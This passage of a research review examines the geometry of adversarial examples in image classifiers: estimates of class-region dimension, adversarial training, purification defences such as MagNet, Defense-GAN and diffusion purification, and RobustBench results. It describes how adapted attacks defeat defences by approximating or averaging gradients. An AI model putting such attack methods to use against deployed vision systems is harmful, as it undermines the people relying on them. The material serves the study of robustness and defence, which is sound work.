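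They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional regions, which were also further from random images. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250 and the 2NN estimate about 150, still well above the values for natural images. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

Samples from the standard network look like noise. A few samples from the most robust networks look like the right animal, but only for the classes whose regions have the lowest dimensions. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, for example, the recognisable horses, dogs and deer came from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

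However, a network can be fairly robust without low-dimensional regions. One network with 43% robust accuracy had participation ratios ranging from 1,397 for the dog region to 3,016 for the frog region. The frog region's ratio was as high as those of the standard network, which has zero robust accuracy.

### Why dimension alone does not bring a region close

Salvatore and colleagues supported their argument with a simple model in which the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a D-dimensional space. If R is the root mean square of its radii, the average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

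(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

The squared difference between two random images averages 1/6 per coordinate. The first part of the formula adds this up over the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The second part is how far the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's surface in the other directions.

They chose radii between 6 and 30 so that the full-dimensional ellipsoid would have roughly the volume they had estimated for the standard network's region. These radii give R ≈ 19.3. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is about 509, almost the same as the 512 between two random images. With d = 3,000, it is 12 + (22.4 − 19.3)², or about 21. The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, so it underestimates the squared distance near full dimension. At d = 3,072 it gives 11, while their simulation gave about 50.

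But the result also depends on R. If the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of only 1, the formula gives a squared distance of (22.6 − 1)², or about 467, so the ellipsoid is hardly closer than a single point. Even the large ellipsoid is too far away to explain adversarial examples. Its squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas the attack by Shamir and colleagues moved CIFAR-10 images by only 0.30.

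The volume assigned to each class also does not determine how close the boundary is to the data. The upright boundary x₁ = 0 and the tilted boundary x₁ + 20x₂ = 0 both give each class half of the plane, but the tilted one is 20 times closer to the data.

Any classifier that must always choose a class also assigns far more volume to its classes than natural images occupy. Ten classes together cover the whole space, so the average class gets a tenth of it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimate that an average class of seed photographs occupies only about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the space of all 32 × 32 images. Even a perfectly robust classifier would have this excess if it had no "none of these" option, so the extra volume matters only if it comes close to natural images. A classifier can keep the excess out of its confident regions by being unsure about noise, but ordinary networks become confident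 after small changes to the noise.

### How much of the estimate is starting noise

In the strict mathematical sense, every perceptual manifold defined by a probability threshold has the full dimension of the input space. The network's probability changes continuously with the input, so every image above the threshold has a small ball of images around it that are also above the threshold. The dimension is therefore 3,072 for every CIFAR-10 network, robust or not. The set of images that people recognise as cats also has full dimension, because people still see a cat after a tiny change to any combination of pixels. The differences between the estimates must come from the shape of the regions or the way the samples were produced.

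The sampling probably explains most of the result for the standard network. A uniformly random colour value has a variance of 1/12, or 0.083, and images made of such values vary equally in all directions. If a short step takes such an image into the region, the samples will still vary almost equally in all directions, and the participation ratio will be close to 3,072 whatever the region's shape.

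Salvatore and colleagues' own analysis fits this explanation. For standard networks, the variances have a narrow peak around 0.1, and the samples have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise.

We can also calculate both estimates for pure noise that no network has altered. For N images in D dimensions, the participation ratio would be about D/(1 + D/N), which is 3,063 for a million CIFAR-sized images. By a rough calculation, the 2NN estimate would be about 450, or 500 if every colour value were either 0 or 1. These are close to the values reported for the standard network. For a million 224 × 224-pixel images, pure noise would give a participation ratio of about 131,000 and a 2NN estimate of about 3,500, again close to the values reported for CLIP. The similarity to pure noise would also explain why the caption of random letters made no difference.

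A different starting point should give a very different estimate for the same region. If we start from photographs of other objects and push them into the cat region of a standard network, they need to move only a very short distance, so their participation ratio should stay close to that of natural photographs.

In an informal experiment, a blogger started the gradient ascent from single-colour images and got a participation ratio of about 3 and a 2NN estimate of about 13. If the colours were random, one would expect a ratio of 3, because three numbers specify a colour.

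The blogger also objected that natural photographs are only a small part of what people can recognise, since we can still recognise a cat surrounded by strong noise. Including such images raised both estimates for human perception to about 250, which is also the participation ratio of the most robust networks. This was one person's quick test, and the result depends on the amount of noise added. But the objection is sound, because the figure of 10 describes a collection of photographs rather than all the images that people would call cats.

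The starting noise may also explain the correlation with robust accuracy. Gradient ascent has to change an image much more before a robust network classifies it with high confidence. For the lowest-dimensional regions, the squared distance from start to finish was about 600, more than the 512 between two unrelated noise images, so little of the original noise may remain. A low participation ratio could then be a result of robustness rather than its cause. The sampling method also varied somewhat, because Salvatore and colleagues sometimes had to add noise or momentum to the ascent, mostly for the more robust networks.

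In robust networks, smoother patterns replace the noise in the samples. These patterns are closer to those of natural images, but the main directions in which the samples vary match those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

### Cutting the region with random slices

An earlier method does not depend on the variance of the starting images. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took random flat slices through the input space, each passing through a training image of a class other than the target. They searched each slice for an input that the network assigned to the target class with at least 50% confidence, and increased the number of dimensions in the slice until the search usually succeeded.

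The method relies on counting dimensions. In three-dimensional space, a plane and a line usually meet, because 2 + 1 = 3, but two lines usually don't. So if slices of dimension d* are just large enough to meet a region, the region's effective dimension is D − d*. For regions that are not flat, a theorem by Gordon replaces the dimension with a measure of how wide the region looks from the starting image.

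For a network with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, all ten classes had effective dimensions above 3,000, so slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach each class. Drawing the starting images from different distributions had no effect. These results are better evidence than the participation ratio that a network's class regions can be reached from almost anywhere. They do not show that the regions are close, because the search had no limit on distance. With a linear classifier, for example, almost any random line reaches both classes, however far away the boundary is.

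Fort and colleagues also found that better networks tended to have higher-dimensional regions, which seems to contradict the 2026 result. Two of the researchers worked on both papers. The dimension rose with more training images and wider networks, and fell when the training labels were random. Networks with higher-dimensional regions were also more robust to random noise and other common image corruptions. But averaging several networks' predictions improved accuracy while lowering the dimension.

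The two results can both be true, since the 2022 experiments did not measure adversarial robustness and used a different definition of dimension. But they show that networks with smaller dimensions do not always have more human-like vision.

The papers also disagree about natural images. Fort and colleagues gave a participation ratio of 260 for a typical CIFAR-10 class, while the 2026 paper gave about 10. The lower figure is more credible because Fort and colleagues also found that about 98 principal components contain 90% of a class's variance, which would limit the participation ratio to about 98/0.9², or 121, well below the 260 they reported.

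### Is every class close to every image?

Salvatore and colleagues mainly add a claim about the whole input space, including noise, whereas boundary tilting and the dimpled manifold model describe the boundary near natural data. They measured the distance to the "truck" region from natural images and from random noise. Across their networks, the distance was consistently shorter from natural images, but only slightly.

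The difference would probably be larger if training brought the boundary close mainly around the data. The small difference fits better with the proofs that random networks are fragile at any given input, and with the finding that regions of one class also connect noise images. But the comparison is rough, because gradient ascent does not necessarily take the shortest path, and natural images differ from noise in contrast as well as content.

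If the claim is right, an attacker should also be able to choose which wrong class the model outputs with little extra change to the image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this with photographs of seeds and food and with AI-generated pictures, at four resolutions from 64 to 400 pixels across. Forcing a particular wrong answer took only modestly larger changes than forcing any wrong answer, and the difference shrank as the resolution rose. They also derived this result from high-dimensional geometry, but doubted that real images satisfy the proof's assumptions.

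Still, some classes are closer than others. In the 50 close directions that Paiton and colleagues found around each image of a car, the wrong classes were only about as varied as if two or three of the nine possible classes had appeared equally often. Other classes may be only slightly further away, since the search recorded just the nearest one in each direction. In the ordinary network, the perturbations became noticeable only beyond the 50th direction, so other classes could well lie at distances a person would not notice.

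For robust networks, the distance to a particular class is a poor guide to the distance at which an attack succeeds, because adversarial examples can remain close to natural images after most of the network's confident class regions have moved far away. A squared distance of 600 from random noise to a class region is an L2 distance of about 24, and the distances from natural images were only slightly shorter. Yet the network with 71% robust accuracy gets 29% of test images wrong when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255, an L2 distance of at most 1.74. The gap is partly because the attacker needs only a bare majority for any wrong class, while the sampling required 90% confidence in a chosen one. Gradient ascent may also have taken a much longer path than necessary.

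## Defences that act on the space around the data

If classifiers fail because of how they behave off the data manifold, a defence could either train the classifier to answer correctly throughout a region around the manifold or move each input back to the manifold before classifying it. Both approaches therefore test the geometric accounts. Training has worked much better, although the most robust networks still misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images under attack. Moving inputs back looked promising until attackers took the defence into account. That failure is weak evidence about the geometry, because the step that moves inputs back is learned and makes mistakes.

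### Covering a neighbourhood of the manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell studied the first remedy in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. They give each class its own manifold and surround it with a tube containing every input within a distance ε of the manifold. A classifier withstands all perturbations of size up to ε only if it classifies every point in the tube correctly. The tube has as many dimensions as the input space, even if the manifold has only two.

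Adversarial training fills the tube with balls, since it teaches the network to give each training point's label to everything within a fixed distance of that point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared this with the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point. In their example, the two classes are flat, k-dimensional and two units apart, so the best boundary runs one unit from each. Suppose that every point of a class has a training point within δ, and take an input that lies ε off its own class:

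1. The closest training point of its own class is at most √(ε² + δ²) away, and the other class is at least 2 − ε away.
2. The nearest-neighbour rule is right if the first distance is smaller than the second, which requires δ to be at most 2√(1 − ε).
3. Training on balls of radius 1 guarantees the right answer only if the input is inside a ball, which requires δ to be at most √(1 − ε²).

For ε = 0.5, these limits are 1.41 and 0.87. The number of training points needed grows like 1/δᵏ, so the effect of this difference compounds with every dimension. With 30 dimensions, training on balls needs about 2.4 million times as many points. For any ε, the factor is at least 2^(k/2).

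The theorem compares guarantees, and it assumes that the network may be wrong anywhere outside the balls. Real networks often classify points correctly some distance beyond them.

The problem gets worse as codimension rises. Suppose the classes are two-dimensional and the training points form a grid, with every point of the class within 1 of a training point. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound, balls of radius 1 around the training points then fill at most π/D of the tube of radius 1, where D is the number of input coordinates. This limit is 31% for 10 coordinates, 3% for 100 and 0.6% for 500. The balls cover the whole manifold, but they get narrower with distance from it, and in high codimension nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer edge. For a square with sides of length 20, about 225 training points are enough to cover the square in any number of dimensions, but covering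 its tube in 500 dimensions takes at least 32,000.

A robust boundary can also require a larger network. A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces, which in the plane are straight line segments. A boundary that separates concentric circles of radius 1 and 3 needs at least three segments. It needs at least eight if it must also stay 0.9 away from both circles, and at least 23 if it must stay 0.99 away. For concentric spheres, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the dimension.

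#### Circles, planes and digits

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on these two circles, with 1,000 points on each, and added more and more empty coordinates. The networks became steadily easier to fool. They also measured how many perturbations lay within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle. The last column gives the same share for random vectors, which follows from the geometry:

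| Codimension | Adversarial perturbations | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The perturbations are clearly more perpendicular than chance when the codimension is low, but not when it is 500. The comparison also counts the radial direction, which separates the two classes, as perpendicular, so it does not show that the perturbations used the empty coordinates.

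In another experiment, the two classes were parallel planes, and the networks were adversarially trained against perturbations of size up to 1. Attacks smaller than 1 still succeeded, and the distance they needed shrank as the codimension rose. Increasing the training set from 450 to 6,498 points made the networks more robust, but still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points, which made no errors. However, parallel planes suit the nearest-neighbour rule unusually well, and the same rule fails on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres.

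On MNIST, the nearest-neighbour rule matched Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. At 0.5, it still classified 78% of the perturbed digits correctly, while the network got none right. But the attack targeted the networks rather than the nearest-neighbour rule. An attacker who may change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any digit into the same uniform grey picture, so no classifier could get 78% right under an attack aimed at it. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked the nearest-neighbour rule, they succeeded, and the resulting images began to look like digits of the other class. In one case, most people would see an 8, but the adversarially trained network was 91% confident that it was a 0.

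#### Different norms favour different boundaries

The boundary equally far from two classes also depends on how distance is measured. If the classes are concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, the boundary equally far from both in L2 distance is a sphere midway between them, 0.15 from every point on the inner sphere. The boundary equally far from both in L∞ distance comes within an L2 distance of 0.033 of the points where the coordinate axes meet the inner sphere. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that this L2 distance shrinks like one over the square root of the dimension.

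They concluded that no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms, but this example does not establish that. If robustness means the smallest distance from either sphere to the boundary, the midway boundary is optimal in both norms.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used the result to explain a weakness of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which was trained against L∞ attacks. Its accuracy fell to 35% under L2 attacks and to 0% under attacks that limit only the number of changed pixels. In their view, the network had simply learned the boundary it was trained to learn, whereas other researchers had called the weakness overfitting to the L∞ norm.

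### Moving inputs back to the manifold

The second remedy leaves the classifier unchanged. A defender trains a model of natural images, replaces every incoming image with a similar one that the model can produce, and classifies the replacement. This should remove a perturbation that is perpendicular to the manifold. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi's proof supports the idea, since with an exact projection, a classifier robust to perturbations of a given size along the manifold would become robust to perturbations half that size in every direction.

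Shamir and colleagues mention two early defences of this kind. MagNet, which Meng and Chen proposed in 2017, passes each image through an autoencoder and rejects those that the autoencoder reproduces badly. Defense-GAN, which Samangouei and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses a generator that turns short random codes into realistic images. For each input, the defence starts from several random codes and uses gradient descent to search for the code whose image is closest to the input. The classifier then receives only that generated image.

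*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed a version that uses diffusion models. The defence adds noise to the image and then removes it, using enough noise to remove the perturbation but not so much that it destroys the image's content.

All three defences did very well in their first evaluations, and diffusion purification appeared to beat the best adversarially trained networks of the time. These results overstated the defences' robustness, because an attacker can target the whole system instead of the classifier alone. If the replacement step has no usable gradient, the attacker can run it as normal but compute the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged, which is roughly true when the replacement is close to the input. If the step is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

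Carlini and Wagner fooled MagNet almost every time with attacks adapted to the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner fooled Defense-GAN on nearly half of the MNIST digits they tried. Diffusion purification has resisted attacks better, but adapted attacks have reduced its robust accuracy to well below that of the best adversarially trained networks.

This history has influenced how researchers measure progress. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up a public ranking based on AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks. They generally accept only defences with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop, explaining that other defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. The rules exclude Defense-GAN, which relies on a search, and diffusion purification, which adds random noise.

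*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports robust accuracy under AutoAttack that exceeds the next best method's by an average of 0.36 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.84 points on ImageNet. Adapted attacks have reduced the accuracy of earlier purifiers by far more than these margins, so the gains are weak evidence of an advance.

#### What the failures imply

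The failure of these defences does not count against the off-manifold account, because the projection is inexact. On CIFAR-10, the distance between an image and its reconstruction by Shamir and colleagues' autoencoder was 26 times the length of an adversarial perturbation. An autoencoder is also a neural network with input gradients, so a small change to its input can make it output an image that the classifier gets wrong. The defence then has an off-manifold weakness in the projection instead of the classifier.

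Some failures do show a limit of the account. Athalye and colleagues found images that Defense-GAN's generator could produce exactly and that still fooled the classifier. These are on-manifold adversarial examples, at least for the generator's version of the manifold, so even a perfect projection onto the generator's surface would leave them unchanged.

Robustness from diffusion purification would not prove much either. Liu and Wei found that the method moves images further from their clean originals, so the robustness cannot come simply from undoing the perturbation and could come from the random noise instead.

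A fair test of projection needs images whose manifold is known. The drawings of curves used by Kindermans and Staats come close, although Kindermans and Staats did not test a projection themselves. Pixel attacks fooled their network, but nearly all attacks along the manifold failed. An exact projection would turn every pixel attack into a change along the manifold, so it should have removed most of the network's errors.

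### Robust accuracy in late 2026

Adversarial training still leads on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives accuracy with and without an attack, with L∞ limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The robust figures come from AutoAttack:

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary WideResNet | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
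| CIFAR-10 | Best on RobustBench, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Best on RobustBench | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet | AdvXL, 2024 | not given here | 71.0% |

The highest CIFAR-10 figure comes from Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and added images from a diffusion model to the training set. For ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained AdvXL, a network with a billion parameters, on about a billion captioned web images. To reduce the computation, they began with small images and weak attacks, then switched to full-size images and stronger attacks for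 a short final stage.

Neither figure seems to have a clear successor. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) still uses adversarially trained networks from the RobustBench list as its robust ImageNet classifiers.

Much of the progress has come from more training images, which fits Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's argument about coverage. Wu and colleagues tested this with a smaller transformer. Trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, it classified 56.9% of test images correctly under a PGD attack. This rose to 73.8% when nine out of ten training images came from the diffusion model. A larger network and three times as much training each raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only about one percentage point. But transformers need unusually many images to avoid overfitting, and accuracy without an attack also rose, from 77.2% to 94.4%. Better coverage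 of the space around the manifold is therefore only part of the explanation.

AdvXL also suggests that the conflict between norms is not yet the main obstacle in practice. Wang and colleagues trained it only against L∞ attacks, but report that it improved on the best earlier L∞-trained networks by about 14 percentage points under L2 attacks and 13 under L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all pixel changes.

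Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may never reach 100% under the current rules. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the source of the 73.71% result, used 300 million generated images and found that performance approaches a limit as networks and datasets grow. People also misclassified many of the perturbed images that its best network got wrong, so those images are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. The network's error rate of about 26% therefore overstates how far it falls short of human vision.

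### Penalising the sensitivity itself

None of the leading methods explicitly uses the data manifold. If off-manifold sensitivity is the problem, a more direct remedy would be to penalise it during training, to reduce it further than smaller starting weights or an L2 weight penalty can.

A recent method that does use a manifold works almost the other way round. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) is meant for datasets in which some classes have very few images. Its attack looks for a perturbation δ that makes

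loss(x + δ, y) − λ · distance( φ(x + δ), M_y )

as large as possible within the usual L∞ limit. Here φ(x + δ) is the network's internal representation of the perturbed image, M_y is the manifold of representations for the correct class y, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The attack therefore favours perturbed images that still resemble their class from the network's point of view. Stutz and colleagues found that training on on-manifold examples did not protect against ordinary attacks, which might make this approach look unpromising. But this manifold lies in the network's representations, and an off-manifold change to the pixels can still end up close to it.

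Earlier attempts to shape the gradient without adversarial training had mixed results. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks* (2020) trained a network so that its input gradients would resemble natural images. Success would have turned the gradients toward the manifold, but RobustBench lists the network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 0.26%. *Manifold Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which trains a network to respond similarly to neighbouring inputs, scores 1.35%. *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2019) reached 38.5% by penalising the curvature of the loss around each image.

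Penalising the gradient's length seems to work better than changing its appearance, at least in large modern networks. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) applied this penalty to natural images, without using adversarial examples. Its best ImageNet network has a robust accuracy of 53.82% in Croce and colleagues' list, only about six percentage points below the leader. Its accuracy without an attack is slightly higher than the leader's.

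In an ordinary network, the gradient points mostly off the data manifold, so the penalty on its size probably acts mainly on off-manifold sensitivity. It also reduces useful on-manifold sensitivity. Penalising only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the manifold would test the geometric accounts more directly, but this would need reliable tangent directions, which nobody yet has for photographs.
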